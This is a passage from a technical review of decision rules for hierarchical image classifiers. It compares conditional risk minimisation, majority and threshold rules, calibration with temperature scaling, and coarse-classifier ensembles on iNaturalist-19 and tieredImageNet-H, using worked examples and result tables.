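On iNaturalist-19, where every species belongs to a lowest-level group, this means that CRM can only leave a mistake of height 1 as it is or make it worse. In Garg and colleagues' baseline, 59% of all mistakes had height 1. CRM could therefore improve at most 41%, and some of those must have had a top probability above 0.5.

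Accuracy can't rise either, if the probabilities are right. Each time CRM switches from class i to class j, expected accuracy falls by p(i) − p(j), which is five percentage points in the running example. The overall drop is small because CRM keeps confident predictions and switches to a less probable class only when that class has a lower expected height.

Karthik and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They applied CRM to a cross-entropy ResNet-18 and compared it with networks trained by five hierarchy-aware methods, including HXE and soft labels, on tieredImageNet-H and iNaturalist-19. CRM lowered distance@1 only marginally, with almost no loss of accuracy. None of the training-time methods clearly beat the cross-entropy baseline on distance@1, so this small gain was enough for CRM to match or beat all of them.

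### Large gains further down the list

The proof protects only the top answer. The classes below it all have probabilities under 0.5, and CRM can reorder them for every picture. Suppose the network is confident that a picture shows a bus:

| Class | Probability | Rank by probability | Risk | Rank by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bus | 0.90 | 1 | 0.17 | 1 |
| rose | 0.06 | 2 | 1.87 | 3 |
| car | 0.03 | 3 | 1.04 | 2 |
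| sunflower | 0.01 | 4 | 1.92 | 4 |

Car moves above rose in the ranking, although the network assigns rose twice the probability. When nearly all the probability is on one class, the risk of every other class is close to its distance from that class, so the ranking becomes the top class followed by the classes nearest to it in the hierarchy.

For a fixed picture, the expected distance@k of any list is the average risk of the k classes on it. The k classes with the lowest risks therefore give the lowest expected distance@k, again if the probabilities are right. In the table, the expected distance@2 is 1.02 for the two most probable classes and 0.61 for the two classes with the lowest risks.

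This explains why the gains for longer lists are much larger. In Karthik and colleagues' plots, CRM beats all the training-time methods by a wide margin on distance@5 and distance@20. Their cross-entropy model for iNaturalist-19 had an accuracy of 59.6%, a distance@5 of 1.84 and a distance@20 of 2.84. Soft labels with β = 30 reduced these distances to 1.55 and 2.27 but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. CRM reduced both distances further, with almost no loss of accuracy.

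Whether the new list is more useful depends on its purpose. For someone searching a shortlist for the right species, the k most probable classes are better because they are the most likely to include it. In the table, the two most probable classes include the true one 96% of the time, while CRM's two classes include it only 93% of the time. When the top answer is wrong, CRM also fills the list with relatives of that answer. If the picture above shows a rose, ordering by probability puts "rose" second, while CRM puts it behind both vehicles. The reordered list is better when a near miss is still useful, as in a search engine that shows similar items.

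### Measuring whether the probabilities can be trusted

All the guarantees above assume correct probabilities, but real networks only estimate them. The usual check is calibration. For example, a calibrated network correctly classifies about 80% of the pictures for which it gives its top class a probability of 0.8.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, popularised a single number for this, the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a tester sorts the test pictures into bins by the probability of their top class, called the confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

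ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|,

where n_m is the number of pictures in bin m and n is the total. If 60 of 100 pictures have an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the other 40 have 0.50 and 0.45, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of the time were overconfident, and that a simple correction, temperature scaling, worked better on image data than more elaborate ones. It divides all the scores z by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

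p_T(k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. An engineer chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a set of validation images, which takes a fraction of a second. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, this reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling gives the same result. The method therefore also works for a classifier whose internal scores are hidden.

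Karthik and colleagues measured ECE for their networks before and after temperature scaling. Their comparison includes label smoothing, which ignores the tree.

| Training | tieredImageNet-H: before | after | iNaturalist-19: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.61% | 1.61% | 4.32% | 1.42% |
| Label smoothing | 9.61% | 2.33% | 4.93% | 1.11% |
| HXE, α = 0.4 | 2.44% | 2.44% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
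| HXE, α = 0.6 | 6.25% | 3.28% | 5.24% | 5.24% |
| Soft labels, β = 15 | 7.05% | 4.79% | 34.64% | 16.63% |
| Soft labels, β = 5 | 58.99% | 10.92% | 24.53% | 17.20% |

They conclude that the harder a training method pushes a network towards the hierarchy, the less reliable its probabilities become. The soft-label rows for tieredImageNet-H support this strongly. The ideal soft-label network outputs a spread-out version of the posterior, so we should expect a large calibration error. Bertinetto and colleagues' network with β = 5 was right about 63% of the time, so a gap of 59 points is possible only if its stated probabilities were far too low. Temperature scaling removes most of the gap but leaves an error of 10.92%. It corrects the even spread from label smoothing much better, probably because one temperature for all classes can't undo a spread that follows the tree.

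The evidence against HXE is weaker. Its ideal output is the true posterior, so any miscalibration comes from imperfect training. On tieredImageNet-H, its calibration error grows with α. On iNaturalist-19, the error falls from 4.37% at α = 0.2 to 1.13% at 0.4, then rises to 5.24% at 0.6. The error at 0.4 is lower than that of plain cross-entropy even after temperature scaling.

ECE can also fall because accuracy drops towards the stated confidence. This happens with soft labels on iNaturalist-19, where ECE falls from 34.64% at β = 15 to 19.29% at β = 4. At β = 4, the target gives the true species a probability of at most 5%, and the corresponding network in Garg and colleagues' experiments was right only 25% of the time, which leaves a gap of about 20 points.

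A low ECE doesn't guarantee that CRM will pick the class with the lowest true expected cost, because ECE measures calibration only for the top class and CRM uses all the probabilities. Suppose that among pictures with the running example's output, the true shares are 0.40 for rose, 0.30 for sunflower, 0.20 for bus and 0.10 for car. The network's probability for rose is exactly right, so these pictures add nothing to the ECE. But CRM picks "bus", which has a true average cost of 1.50, compared with 0.90 for "rose".

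A better test, suggested by the path formula, is to check the calibration of the group probabilities at every level of the tree. Karthik and colleagues did this by adding up the probabilities within each group. The cross-entropy network became steadily better calibrated towards the root, while some hierarchy-trained networks became worse at higher levels, especially those with a large error to begin with. Plain cross-entropy is thus a sound starting point for CRM, but whether hierarchy-trained networks also benefit from the rule has to be tested directly.

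### How the temperature changes CRM's answers

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes, so the most probable class stays the same and so does the accuracy of a network that answers with it. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other correction that is linear in the scores has this property. CRM's answer can change, though, because the rule adds up probabilities within groups, and the sums depend on the temperature. For the running example:

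| Temperature | rose | sunflower | bus | car | Risk of rose | Risk of bus | CRM's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.492 | 0.008 | 0.377 | 0.123 | 1.01 | 1.12 | rose |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.350 | 0.200 | 1.15 | 1.10 | bus |
| 2 | 0.334 | 0.118 | 0.312 | 0.236 | 1.21 | 1.14 | bus |

The decision switches from rose to bus at a temperature of about 0.74. At 0.5, the decision is still rose, even though the probability of rose is below one half.

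Mattei and Loureiro also prove that the probability of the top class falls steadily as the temperature rises. CRM can change the decision only for pictures whose top probability is below 0.5, so raising the temperature can add pictures to this set but never remove them. As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top class and CRM changes no decisions.

As the temperature rises, CRM's answer can change and then change back. Suppose that five plants share sunflower's 0.05 equally. At a temperature of 1, the answer is still bus, since neither group's total has changed. At 2, the five small probabilities grow enough relative to the others that plants lead vehicles by 0.52 to 0.48, and CRM goes back to rose. High temperatures favour groups with many classes. In a lopsided tree, a very high temperature would make CRM give the same answer for every picture, which would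 be the class with the lowest average distance to all the others.

An engineer who sets the temperature by calibration can't know in advance whether CRM will change more answers or fewer. The networks that Guo and colleagues studied were overconfident, so their best temperature is above 1, which softens their probabilities and leads CRM to change more answers. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found the opposite problem in three newer families of image networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, whose accuracy is higher than their confidence. Their ConvNeXt model had an accuracy of 86.2% on ImageNet and an ECE of 9.4%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.6%. Correcting an underconfident network sharpens its probabilities, so CRM changes fewer answers.

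Underconfidence may explain why CRM did worse than the most-probable-class rule for some pretrained networks in *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025), which compares the two rules on tieredImageNet-H. CRM lowered the average path length in the tree, measured over all pictures, from 2.54 to 2.40 for AlexNet (2012) and from 1.59 to 1.54 for ResNet-18. But it raised the average from 0.81 to 0.83 for a small ConvNeXt and from 0.73 to 0.76 for EfficientNetV2-S. An underconfident network gives too much probability to classes other than its top choice, which can make CRM change answers it should have kept. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because it didn't include recalibrated networks. Another possible cause is that CRM with LCA heights doesn't exactly minimise path length in an uneven tree. Still, the result is a good reason to calibrate a modern network before applying CRM to it.

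Calibration on clean validation pictures may not carry over to difficult ones. Hekler and colleagues tested their networks on ImageNet pictures with 19 types of artificial damage, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. Temperature scaling helped the newer networks at mild levels, but at the two highest levels it made EVA's calibration worse than if they had left it alone, by 1.8 and 3.4 points. This matters for CRM because unclear pictures are the ones where the choice of rule makes a difference. When *To Each Metric Its Decoding* blurred its test pictures, the gap between the best rule for a given score and simpler rules widened with the amount of blur. (The scores in that test also accept a broader group as an answer.)

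### What recalibration leaves behind

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) works out how much imperfect probabilities increase a decision-maker's expected cost when there are only two classes. Its example is a platform that decides whether a post is hate speech. With two classes, minimising expected cost means applying a threshold to the predicted probability. If missing a hateful post is nine times as bad as removing a harmless one, the platform should remove every post whose probability of being hate speech is above 0.1.

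They split the avoidable cost into two parts. One comes from miscalibration, and it arises only when the error puts a probability on the wrong side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, predicting 0.9 when the true frequency is 0.7 does no harm, but predicting 0.55 when it is 0.45 leads to the wrong decision, even though the error is smaller. They prove that correcting the probabilities and then applying the right threshold is the best anyone can do with the classifier's output alone.

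The remaining cost comes from giving the same output to cases with different true probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives 0.5 to a large set of posts, but the true probability is 0.8 for half of them and 0.2 for the rest. The average is 0.5, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated, but any decision based on its output is wrong half the time. A classifier that could tell the two halves apart would be wrong only 20% of the time. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the variance of the true probabilities behind one output the grouping loss, and they derive upper and lower bounds on how much it adds to the expected cost. It adds the most when the calibrated probability is near the decision threshold.

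Their experiments covered six pretrained language classifiers, 14 hate-speech data sets and 11 thresholds. The estimated cost of miscalibration predicted very well how much recalibration improved the decisions (r² = 0.88), whereas ECE predicted it very poorly. More elaborate recalibration methods improved decisions no more than isotonic regression, a standard method that fits a rising curve to the observed frequencies. Retraining the last layer improved decisions further, as did training a second model on the inputs and the first model's output. One version of the second-model approach took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

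The proofs cover only two classes, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues leave the extension to more classes for future work. The basic argument still applies to CRM. For all pictures with the same list of probabilities, the best single answer is the one with the lowest expected cost under the true class shares among those pictures. But with 1,010 species, hardly any two pictures produce the same list, so nobody can measure those shares directly, and one fitted temperature is a crude substitute. Even knowing the exact shares would not reduce the grouping loss, because telling apart pictures with identical outputs requires extra information from a retrained network or a second classifier.

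## Answering with a coarser class when the model is unsure

CRM always answers with a leaf of the tree. In the running example it answers "bus", although the model assigns that class a probability of only 0.35. A rule that may also answer with inner nodes could answer "vehicle" instead. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024) give a medical example in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*. For one brain scan, a classifier assigns a probability of 0.33 to each of three malignant tumour types. With a tree, it can answer "malignant" with a probability of 0.99 instead of guessing one of the three types or abstaining.

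Adding up the leaves gives vehicle a probability of 0.55 and plant 0.45, and the root, which contains every class, always has 1.

The table of costs has to change, because LCA height gives no reason to answer coarsely. If the picture shows a bus, "vehicle" has a height of 1 and "bus" has 0. If it shows a car, both have a height of 1, and if it shows a plant, both have 2. So "bus" is never worse than "vehicle", and the same holds for any leaf and any group that contains it. The usual alternative is path length, the number of steps between the answer and the true class:

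| Answer | Steps to rose, sunflower, bus, car | Expected path length |
|---|---|---|
| rose | 0, 2, 4, 4 | 2.30 |
| bus | 4, 4, 0, 2 | 2.20 |
| plant | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2.10 |
| root | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 |
| vehicle | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 1.90 |

"Vehicle" is the best answer. Even the root, which says nothing about the picture, has a lower expected cost than "bus".

### Why the threshold is one half

Start at the root and consider moving the answer one step down, to node n. If the true class lies below n, the path gets one step shorter. Otherwise it gets one step longer. The expected change is therefore

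(1 − p(n)) − p(n) = 1 − 2p(n),

which is negative only when p(n) is above 0.5. At most one child of any node can have more than half the probability, so there is only one way down, and the best answer is the deepest node on it that still has more than 0.5. Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015), in *Convex Calibrated Surrogates for Hierarchical Classification*, proved this and noted with surprise that the lengths of the edges don't matter. If a step has length w, the change is w(1 − 2p(n)), which has the same sign.

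Ramaswamy and colleagues relate the rule to classification with a reject option, where a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of ½. There, too, answering minimizes expected loss only when the top class has at least half the probability. The rule, which later papers call the majority rule, applies this test at every level of the hierarchy and returns the deepest class that passes.

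To make the classifier more cautious, an engineer can add a penalty c for each level of depth in the answer. This raises the probability threshold to (1 + c)/2, so a penalty of half a step (c = 0.5) requires a probability of 0.75.

### Accuracy needs a measure of specificity beside it

If "vehicle" counts as correct for a bus, so does the root of the hierarchy, and a classifier that always answers with the root would be 100% accurate but give no information. A coarse answer is more likely to be correct partly because it is less specific, so accuracy measured this way cannot be meaningfully compared with ordinary top-1 accuracy.

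In 2012 Deng, Krause and colleagues, in *Hedging Your Bets*, proposed to fix the accuracy and make the answers as specific as possible. A common measure of specificity is the information in a node,

I(n) = log(number of classes / number of classes below n).

With logarithms to base 2, a leaf in the running example has 2 bits, a group has 1 and the root has 0. The DARTS algorithm answers with the node that has the highest (I(n) + λ) · p(n), and it searches for the λ that gives the required accuracy on held-out pictures. Raising λ favours more probable nodes, and eventually the root. Deng (2012) reports in a thesis that the algorithm guaranteed 90% accuracy on 10,000 classes while giving informative answers 83% of the time. Two years earlier, the best leaf classifier on about as many categories had been right 6.4% of the time. Most of that difference arises because a correct coarser class counts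 as a right answer for DARTS, while the leaf classifier had to name the exact leaf.

DARTS can skip useful answers because varying λ doesn't produce every compromise between accuracy and specificity. In the running example, it returns "rose" when λ is below 1.33 and the root when λ is above that, and no value of λ gives "vehicle".

Valmadre (2022), in *Hierarchical classification at multiple operating points*, uses a simpler rule, which answers with the most informative node whose probability exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 this is the majority rule. Sweeping the threshold gives a whole curve of correctness against specificity, so nobody has to judge a classifier by one arbitrary point. Goren and colleagues' Climbing rule starts from the most probable leaf and moves up until the probability reaches the threshold. The rules disagree about the running example:

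| Rule | Answer |
|---|---|
| Most probable class | rose |
| CRM with LCA heights | bus |
| Expected information: highest I(n) · p(n) | rose |
| Majority | vehicle |
| Plurality: most informative node that is more probable than every node except its own ancestors | vehicle |
| Climbing, threshold 0.5 | root |

Climbing ends at the root because its path from rose goes through plant, which has a probability of only 0.45. But raising the threshold for climbing can never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Valmadre's threshold rule doesn't guarantee this. If the picture shows a rose, raising the threshold from 0.38 to 0.5 changes the rule's answer from "rose" to "vehicle", which is wrong.

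### Do coarse answers need a network trained for them?

Valmadre trained a ResNet-18 with several losses on 10,000 species, with 50 pictures of each. The conditional softmax did worse than an ordinary softmax with summed probabilities along almost the whole trade-off curve between correct and informative answers, even though it chooses among broad groups before narrow ones. With thresholds set so that 95% of answers were correct, the ordinary softmax's answers captured 45.9% of the information in the true labels, compared with 35.7% for the conditional softmax. HXE did not help either, since its best setting reduced it to ordinary cross-entropy.

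A further test suggests why. A network trained only on the groups at the third level of the taxonomy put 82.7% of pictures in the right group. A network trained on species, with its probabilities summed within each group, put 87.3% in the right group. Broad groups are varied and seem easier to learn as a collection of species than as a single class.

Training can improve coarse answers, although most of the losses designed around the tree did not. When Valmadre removed half the species from training and tested on pictures of them, the conditional softmax did slightly better than the ordinary one, with an average precision of 51.6% against 49.5%. One new loss, which requires a larger gap between the score of the true class and the scores of wrong nodes, also beat the ordinary softmax on known species. It captured 50.7% of the information at 95% correctness.

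Goren and colleagues compared rules on 1,115 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. They measure specificity by coverage, which is I(n) divided by its value for a leaf, so "vehicle" has a coverage of 0.5. Their baseline answers with the most probable leaf if its probability is high enough and with the root otherwise. Climbing reduced the area under the curve of error against coverage by 14.9% on average, and Valmadre's threshold rule reduced it by 6.9%, but only Climbing used temperature scaling in that comparison. When every rule used it, including the baseline, the reductions were 12.5% and 11.1%, so using either rule matters far more than which of the two is used.

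They also tried fine-tuning networks with a loss based on lowest common ancestors. It improved the area by only 3% to 5%.

To reach a target accuracy, the method finds the lowest threshold at which the answer is right for each picture in a labelled set. It sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one at the position matching the target, such as number 4,751 of 5,000 for 95%. On new pictures, the accuracy missed the target by an average of 0.02 percentage points, against 0.69 for DARTS, with a coverage of 0.76 against 0.74. At a target of 99%, the coverage was 0.40 against 0.22. The guarantee assumes that new pictures resemble the labelled ones.

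### Finding the best node for any reasonable cost

The majority rule is optimal for path length, but people score hierarchical classifiers in many other ways. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* gives a general method for finding the node with the lowest expected cost. It applies to costs that the paper calls hierarchically reasonable, which meet two conditions for every node n and its parent:

- if the true class is not below n, answering n costs more than answering the parent
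- if the true class is below n, answering n costs less than answering the parent

When the picture shows a guitar, a measure of mistake severity must rate "musical instrument" as a better answer than both "piano" and "object". Path length does this. LCA height doesn't rate "musical instrument" above "piano", because it penalizes an over-specific wrong answer no more than that answer's parent.

Trying every node means computing an expected cost over all leaves for each one. The method avoids most of that work by discarding nodes on the basis of their probabilities. For the step from a parent down to n, let m and M be the smallest and largest saving when the true class is below n, and let a and A be the smallest and largest extra cost when it isn't. Then:

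- if p(n) > A / (A + m), the parent can't be the best answer
- if p(n) < a / (a + M), n can't be the best answer

In the first case, even the smallest reduction in loss, weighted by p(n), outweighs the largest increase, weighted by 1 − p(n). In the second, even the largest reduction, weighted by p(n), is outweighed by the smallest increase, weighted by 1 − p(n). When the loss is path length, all four amounts are 1, so both thresholds are 0.5, which gives the majority rule.

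The Wu-Palmer score shows why the choice of cost matters. This similarity is twice the depth of the lowest common ancestor divided by the sum of the depths of the answer and the true class, and the cost is 1 minus the similarity. An answer in the wrong top-level branch always has a cost of 1, however specific it is, so the cost violates the first condition. The paper proves that the method still works if the thresholds are multiplied by the probability of the top-level branch.

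In the running example, moving from "vehicle" to "bus" lowers the cost by 1/3 if the picture shows a bus and raises it by 1/6 if it shows a car. "Bus" is therefore better than "vehicle" if its probability exceeds (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3 of the probability of "vehicle", or 0.18. Its probability is 0.35, so "vehicle" is ruled out. Likewise, "rose" rules out "plant", and "sunflower" is ruled out because it falls below its own threshold. The remaining answers, "rose", "bus" and "car", have expected costs of 0.575, 0.55 and 0.625. The best answer is "bus", whereas path length gave "vehicle" with the same probabilities.

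Pruning leaves few nodes in a large tree. The probabilities at each level add up to at most 1, so if no threshold is below 0.1, at most ten nodes per level can remain. The number of candidates therefore grows with the depth of the tree, not with its number of nodes. For a tree with N nodes, L leaves and depth D, the work per picture falls from the order of N × L to D × L + N. On iNaturalist-19, finding the best answer for the Wu-Palmer score took 2.3 milliseconds per picture, compared with 290 milliseconds when trying every node.

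### Answers that combine several nodes

A single node sometimes describes the model's uncertainty poorly. If a picture could show either a rose or a bus, the smallest group containing both is the root, which covers every class. In *Set-valued prediction in hierarchical classification with constrained representation complexity*, Mortier, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2022) call predicting only single inner nodes a very strong restriction, and they relax it.

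*To Each Metric Its Decoding* allows any set of nodes, scored by the hierarchical F-score. The score adds all ancestors to the answer and to the true class, and compares the two enlarged sets. Precision is the share of the answer's nodes that are right, and recall is the share of the true nodes that the answer includes. The hierarchical F-score combines them as

hF_β = (1 + β²) / (β² / recall + 1 / precision),

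where a larger β gives recall more weight.

The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the size of the tree, but the search has a shortcut. When all leaves have depth D, the expected score of an answer that has k nodes, ancestors included, is

(1 + β²) / (k + β²(D + 1)) × (sum of the k probabilities).

For a given k, the best choice is simply the k most probable nodes. A parent is never less probable than its child, so this choice includes the necessary ancestors. The method tries each k in turn. For β = 1 in the running example, this gives:

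| k | Node added | Answer | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | root | root | 0.500 |
| 2 | vehicle | vehicle | 0.620 |
| 3 | plant | vehicle or plant | 0.667 |
| 4 | rose | vehicle or rose | 0.686 |
| 5 | bus | bus or rose | 0.688 |

The search can stop there, because the paper proves that the best answer never includes a node with a probability below 1 / (1 + β²(D + 1)), which is 0.25 here. The total work is on the order of D² × N. The paper also extends the method to leaves at different depths.

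The table also shows a weakness of the score. "Vehicle or plant" scores 0.667 and the root scores 0.500, although both cover every class and so give a user the same information.

### How much the best rule gains

The proofs assume correct probabilities, so *To Each Metric Its Decoding* tests the rules on well-known pretrained ImageNet networks and on ResNet-18 models fine-tuned with ordinary and hierarchy-aware methods. It scores them on six measures: path length, Wu-Palmer, an information-based version of Wu-Palmer, and hierarchical F-scores with β = 0.5, 1 and 2. The optimal rule for each measure beat the average of the other rules by 1% to 5%, except on path length, where it gained about 10%. The paper calls path length "mistake severity", but averages it over all pictures, including those the model classifies correctly.

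These are the average path lengths for the fine-tuned models:

| Training | iNaturalist-19: most probable class | CRM | Majority | tieredImageNet-H: most probable class | CRM | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.95 | 1.91 | 1.63 | 1.83 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| HXE, α = 0.1 | 1.88 | 1.87 | 1.58 | 1.85 | 1.78 | 1.62 |
| HXE, α = 0.6 | 2.42 | 2.41 | 1.96 | 2.30 | 2.22 | 1.96 |
| Soft labels | 1.94 | 1.95 | 1.68 | 1.84 | 1.75 | 1.59 |
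| Conditional softmax | 1.96 | 1.99 | 1.68 | 1.98 | 1.99 | 1.79 |
| Points on a sphere | – | – | – | 5.66 | 4.54 | 4.18 |

The majority rule helps every model, however it was trained. For the cross-entropy model on iNaturalist-19, it shortens the average path by 0.32. CRM, which must answer with a species, shortens it by only 0.04, so nearly all of the majority rule's gain comes from being able to answer with a group.

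For the same reason, these figures shouldn't be compared with the hierarchical distance@1 of leaf classifiers. Half of 1.63 is 0.82, which looks slightly better than the 0.83 that Garg and colleagues reported for HAF on the same species. But HAF predicts a species for every picture, while the majority rule sometimes gives only a coarser class. The path length is one step for the right lowest-level group and two for a sibling species, so by this measure the coarser answer is half as bad as the wrong species. That weighting may suit a biologist who can finish the identification by hand, but not a system that needs a species name to proceed.

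The F-scores depend on what the user values in the same way. For the cross-entropy model on iNaturalist-19, when β is 0.5, which favours precision, the majority rule scores 90.9 and the most probable class scores 87.8. When β is 2, the majority rule scores 86.4 and the most probable class still scores 87.8. The optimal rule scores highest in both cases, with 91.8 when β is 0.5 and 89.5 when β is 2, but part of its lead comes from being the only rule that can answer with several nodes.

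The pretrained ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2-S are exceptions, as they were for CRM. Their average path lengths under the majority rule, 0.83 and 0.74, are slightly longer than those of the most probable class. Underconfidence may again be the cause, since it would make the rule stop too high in the tree.

### Blurred pictures

As with CRM, the choice of rule matters only when the probability is spread over several classes. This happens in the running example, where the rules in this section give five different answers. Choosing the right rule should therefore help more on pictures that are harder to identify.

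*To Each Metric Its Decoding* tests this by increasingly blurring the test pictures while keeping the networks fixed. For one photograph of a golden retriever, the most-probable-class rule continues to give specific classes and is wrong at the two strongest levels of blur. The optimal rule for the F-score with β = 1 switches to "hunting dog", which is still right, and the majority rule eventually switches to "carnivore".

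The optimal rule's advantage, averaged over networks and data sets, grew with the blur for path length and all three F-scores. For the two Wu-Palmer scores, it shrank under light blur and grew only under stronger blur, which the paper describes as unexpected. Blur may also make the networks' probabilities less accurate, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty. The optimal rules still performed best in these tests.

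## Adding a separately trained coarse classifier at test time

A decision rule treats two pictures the same way if the network gives the same output for both, but a second network that also takes the picture as input may be able to distinguish them. *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification* (Jain, Karthik and Gandhi, 2023) adds a network that sorts pictures only into broad groups, a method called Hierarchical Ensembles (HiE).

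HiE trains one network on the leaf classes and another on their parents. On iNaturalist-19, the first chooses among 1,010 species and the second among 72 genera. Both are ResNet-18s trained with ordinary cross-entropy. At test time, HiE multiplies the fine network's probability for each class, q, by the coarse network's probability for its parent, r, and rescales the results:

s(k) = q(k) · r(parent of k) / Σ_j q(j) · r(parent of j).

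The answer is the class with the highest s. Suppose that in the running example the coarse network gives "vehicle" 0.7 and "plant" 0.3:

| | rose | sunflower | bus | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine network | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.350 | 0.200 |
| Coarse network, parent | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Product | 0.120 | 0.015 | 0.245 | 0.140 |
| *HiE, rescaled* | 0.231 | 0.029 | 0.471 | 0.269 |

The answer changes from rose to bus, as it does with CRM. But HiE can also change the answer when the top class has more than half the probability, which CRM can't do. If the fine network gives rose 0.60 and bus 0.40, the products are 0.18 and 0.28, and HiE predicts bus. Like CRM, HiE can't correct a mistake of height 1, the most common kind on iNaturalist-19, because it multiplies siblings by the same number and so never changes their order.

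In the table, the two vehicles total 0.74, which is more than either network gave them (0.55 and 0.70). Multiplying treats the networks' outputs as independent evidence, but both networks see the same picture and learned from the same images, so 0.74 is probably overconfident. *ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) trains a network for every level of the tree and combines them with the chain rule. Leaving aside the probability reserved for unknown classes, this would give bus 0.70 × 0.35/0.55 = 0.45 and leave vehicles at 0.70, but it ignores the fine network's own probabilities for the groups.

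### What a correct coarse prediction guarantees

Jain and colleagues prove that if the coarse network's top group is the right one, HiE never lowers the probability of the true class. The denominator in the formula is an average of the coarse probabilities, weighted by how much probability the fine network gives each group. In the example it is 0.45 × 0.3 + 0.55 × 0.7 = 0.52. This average can't exceed the largest coarse probability, which by assumption is the true group's, so HiE multiplies the true class's probability by at least 1. For a picture of a bus, the factor is 0.7/0.52 = 1.35.

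It also follows that if both networks are right, HiE's answer is right, because no other class can have a larger product.

When the fine network is wrong, the theorem doesn't guarantee a right answer or even a milder mistake. Suppose a tree puts cars and motorcycles under "vehicle" and plants on a separate branch. For a picture of a taxi, the fine network gives taxi 0.10, a type of motorcycle 0.50 and rose 0.40. The coarse network correctly ranks cars first with 0.41, followed by plants with 0.39 and motorcycles with 0.20. Multiplying the two networks' probabilities gives 0.041 for taxi, 0.100 for the motorcycle and 0.156 for rose. After normalization, the probability of taxi rises from 0.10 to 0.14, as the theorem requires, but the prediction changes from a motorcycle to a rose, which is a more severe mistake in this tree.

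HiE offers no protection when the coarse network is wrong. If the picture in the running example shows a rose, HiE turns a right answer into a severe mistake. Only an experiment can show whether HiE corrects more mistakes than it introduces.

### How much comes from the rule and how much from the second network

To test the rule without a separate coarse classifier, Jain and colleagues tried HiE-Self, which uses the same formula but gets each group's probability by summing the fine network's probabilities for the classes in it. In the running example, the products are 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.180 for rose and 0.35 × 0.55 = 0.193 for bus, so the answer is again bus. HiE-Self can't change the prediction when the fine network gives one class more than half the probability, because that class's group then also has more than half and every class outside the group has a smaller product.

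| | Top-1 error | Mistake severity | Distance@1 | Distance@5 | Distance@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **iNaturalist-19** | | | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 36.44% | 2.39 | 0.87 | 1.97 | 3.25 |
| HiE-Self | 36.36% | 2.36 | 0.86 | 1.44 | 2.31 |
| HiE | 35.33% | 2.15 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 2.19 |
| **tieredImageNet-H** | | | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 30.64% | 7.07 | 2.17 | 5.70 | 7.25 |
| HiE-Self | 30.78% | 7.05 | 2.19 | 5.35 | 6.92 |
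| HiE | 29.81% | 6.95 | 2.07 | 5.30 | 6.86 |

On both data sets, HiE makes fewer mistakes than the baseline and lowers their total height, so the improvement doesn't come from adding mild mistakes. On iNaturalist-19, the drop in error alone would have lowered distance@1 only to 0.84.

For single answers, nearly all of the benefit comes from the second network. The rule alone accounts for 0.03 of the 0.24 reduction in severity on iNaturalist-19. For shortlists, most of the benefit comes from the rule, since HiE-Self achieves more than four fifths of the reduction in distance@5. CRM with only the baseline network reaches a distance@5 of 1.32, slightly better than HiE, so someone who only needs a good shortlist has little reason to train a second network.

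These results make HiE hard to classify. Jain and colleagues call it post-hoc, which is accurate for the fine network, because it can be any existing model and its weights don't change. But the coarse network has to be trained on labels taken from the hierarchy, and it extracts new information from the image. HiE is therefore a post-hoc way of combining two networks, and only HiE-Self is a post-hoc rule in the strict sense. The same multiplication can also be part of training. *Priority-Aware Clinical Pathology Hierarchy Training for Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) uses seven fine classes and three broad ones, and its loss multiplies each fine class's probability by that of its parent.

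### The missing control: two fine-class networks

In these experiments the coarse network gets no extra label information, because the species determines the genus. Jain and colleagues also trained a single network with an additional loss on the genus. Its error (37.63%) was worse than the baseline's, and its severity (2.37) was about the same. They conclude that separate networks learn complementary features, and cite the finding in *Your "Flamingo" is My "Bird"* that coarse labels harm fine-grained features when one network learns both.

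A simpler explanation, which their experiments don't rule out, is that two separately trained networks make somewhat different mistakes, so combining them usually helps whatever labels they were trained on. The obvious control is an ensemble of two species networks, which would take the same computation as HiE. A stricter version would sum the second species network's probabilities within each genus and use the sums as r. If that did as well as HiE, the coarse training would be irrelevant. Neither Jain and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues, who later reran HiE on four data sets, tested such an ensemble.

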